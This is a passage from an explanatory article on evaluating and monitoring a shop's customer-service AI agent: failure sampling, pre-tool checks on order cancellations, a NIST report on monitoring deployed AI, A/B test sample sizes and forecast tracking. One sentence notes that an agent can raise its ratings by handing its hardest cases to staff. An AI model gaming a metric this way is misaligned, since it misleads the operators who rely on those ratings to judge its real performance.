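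Each failure can become a new row, as Anthropic recommends, but the developer should keep those rows out of the random sample so that finding a fault doesn't lower the estimated pass rate. Complaints are even more skewed, because few customers complain and those who do mostly report severe problems. A customer may not notice for a week that the agent cancelled their order by mistake.

### Monitoring the agent

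Monitoring covers every conversation, whereas people can read only some of them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks in testing and in production, and investigating any difference in the results. The shop could also count the daily calls to each tool. If cancellations double the day after a model update, the shop should find out why.

A live message has no expected call to compare with the agent's call. The number of cancellations could stay steady while the agent cancels the wrong orders. Code can still run a few checks, such as whether the order belongs to the customer and whether its number appears in the conversation. The second check would have caught the agent's failure on row 18, and running it before the tool would have prevented the cancellation.

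There is little agreed guidance on monitoring deployed AI systems. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, of which "functionality" (whether the system still works as intended) is the closest to tool choice. Workshop participants complained that they lacked standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor. Useful measures depend on the product, which makes shared tools hard to build. Logs can expose private information, and people can't review conversations as fast as a busy system produces them. The report lists basic questions that are still open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

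### A/B tests

An A/B test randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one, then compares the results. It measures what happens to real customers, and because both versions run at the same time, a sale or a postal strike affects them equally.

Comparing two versions on live users needs a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 92% correct, the shop needs about 3,200 messages per version, which takes six to seven days if 1,000 messages a day are split between the two. Detecting a fall in wrong cancellations from 2 in 1,000 messages to 1 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 messages per version, or 47 days. Even Meituan's trial, with nearly four million users, was inconclusive about whether the total value of orders had risen (the interval ran from −1.4% to +10.4%).

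*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) adds that A/B tests compete for limited slots, so teams need a way to choose which changes to try. They also expose customers to the new version's mistakes. Nubank limits the damage by starting each version on 1% of traffic, but 1% of the shop's traffic would be ten messages a day, so a fault affecting one message in a hundred would take about ten days to appear.

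The choice of measure also matters. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can get better ratings by handing its hardest cases to staff, which is why Nubank also tracks how many customers it helps without a handoff. A rise in paid orders would be a poor measure of the shop's agent, because its job includes cancelling orders.

The shop's developer can collect some of the missing evidence on tool choice. Before each release, they can record the weighted pass rate as a forecast, then compare it with a random sample of live conversations a month later. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* also freezes its forecasts of user engagement before any customer in the trial sees the change. Samples of 200 conversations would reveal only large differences at first, but after a dozen releases the developer would know roughly how far off the forecasts tend to be.
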